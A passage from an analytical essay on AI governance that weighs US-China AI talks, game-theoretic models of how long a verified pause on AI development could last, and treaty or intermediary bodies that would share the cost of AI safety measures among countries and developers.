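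The two governments have since agreed to talk, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the two sides agreed to a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

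Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Bessent also said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December.

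None of these measures requires either country to develop AI more slowly, so the governments have not yet had to divide a large burden. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, makes a more hopeful case for this kind of cooperation. It argues that the major powers increasingly worry about the same dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that states usually begin with narrow, practical measures and build on them. That may be right, but governments that agree on a danger still have to decide how to divide the burden of reducing it.

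### How long a verified pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research and continue safety research. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. Much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

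Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other never responds, and 1 if the other detects it in time and resumes the race. To remove the gain from cheating, inspectors have to detect it in time in about 32 percent of cases, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. The shorter the catch-up time, the faster inspectors have to work, which costs both countries more.

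| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The pause lasts 18.9 months, after which monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause can't start even at the baseline monitoring cost.

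Unequal strength also shortens the pause. Suppose the leader would win 60 percent of the strategic control at stake in a race, instead of half. The follower then gains less from the agreement, which lasts only 2.9 months if the countries split the cost of monitoring equally. Gan's formulas imply that it would last about 6 months, roughly twice as long, if the leader paid 54 percent.

Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. The result also assumes that overtaking the leader, even temporarily, gives a decisive advantage. With the much higher catastrophe risks in his simulated race, the leader would at first be too afraid of racing to respond to a breach. The agreement would then be workable only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4. Even when a pause is workable, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to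 race, so they have to trust each other enough to start the pause.

### Partial substitutes for a central body

A leading coalition can begin without the holdouts. Gan's model of two countries suggests that this works for a while. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the risk falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for longer, but a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition to AI that surpasses top human experts. If the follower's work remains dangerous after that, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

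*A national regulator* can bind every developer in one country and avoid the antitrust problem, but a rule that is good domestically may do harm when a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, a ceiling on risk, the option that AI Futures Project preferred, reduces the leading country's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Global risk rises because the ceiling slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Fixing research at 5 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent spreads the delay more evenly and reduces global risk to 41 percent.

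Kapelko proposes a neutral intermediary, or "matchmaker", that developers would join voluntarily. It would arrange deals in which developers share compute or data, and charge a fee for each deal to fund alignment research. The fee is meant to equal the extra harm expected from speeding up AI development, like a pollution tax.

Suppose a deal is worth a combined $200 million to two developers, and arranging it themselves would cost $120 million. If a matchmaker arranges it for $80 million, each developer gains $60 million instead of $40 million. Once they know each other, they might be able to arrange the next deal themselves for almost nothing, saving $40 million each in fees. But if the matchmaker would then exclude them from one deal a year worth $60 million to each, bypassing it doesn't pay as long as they value next year's money at more than 40 percent of this year's.

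However, if the fee exceeds $120 million, the developers will make the first deal without the matchmaker. If the deal would cause $500 million of expected harm, a voluntary fee can't cover that harm. Kapelko also recognises that the scheme fails if the research it funds speeds up AI capabilities too much. The matchmaker might raise money for safety, but it can't make anyone slow down.

Rules fixed in advance can work because nobody yet knows whom they will favour. For example, investors accept collective action clauses when they buy a bond, before anyone knows who will hold out. AI developers know who leads today but not who will lead in several years. Suppose that when the testing programme begins, Large and Middle are equally likely to have bargaining weights of 0.6 and 0.3, respectively, or the reverse. Large would pay $79.75 million on average and Middle $39.75 million, while Small would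 pay $15.5 million. The developers could fix those payments now and avoid bargaining again whenever the lead changes. Whoever is ahead later would still be tempted to demand better terms, so the rule needs an enforcer, or the developers need a strong reason to stay in the agreement.

### When the strongest control the central body

The strongest parties may join a central body only if they control it. In 2001 Anne Krueger, then the IMF's second-in-command, proposed a formal procedure for restructuring the debts of states. It required a change to the IMF's charter, which needs 85 percent of the votes. The United States held about 17 percent, enough to block the change, and opposed it. The IMF dropped the plan in 2003.

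Scher and colleagues build unequal bargaining power into the treaty body they propose for halting progress towards superintelligence. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could later add states with significant power or leverage over AI. A technical body would coordinate the limits and inspections, and both countries would also verify compliance independently. They argue that a small council reflects who holds power and can change the rules quickly. They concede that the treaty would give up the US lead, could expose secrets and might create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

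Such a council might bind smaller states, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between its two founding members. Smaller states would also live under limits they hadn't helped write.

A captured body can be worse for a weak party than ordinary bargaining. While participation in the testing programme is voluntary, Large can't charge Middle more than $60 million or Small more than $20 million, because they would refuse. Refusal is their best protection, and a body with the power to bind holdouts would remove it. If Large controlled that body, it could charge Middle $100 million and Small $35 million and pay nothing itself.

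A body captured by Large could still be better for the other developers than no agreement. If an accident would cost Small far more than its fee, Small may accept paying an unfair share of the cost of a measure that prevents one. The founding agreement could also limit the abuse, for example by capping each party's payment at an independent estimate of what that party gains and letting an outside court review the charges. Large would have to accept those limits before the body existed, while it still needed the others' consent.
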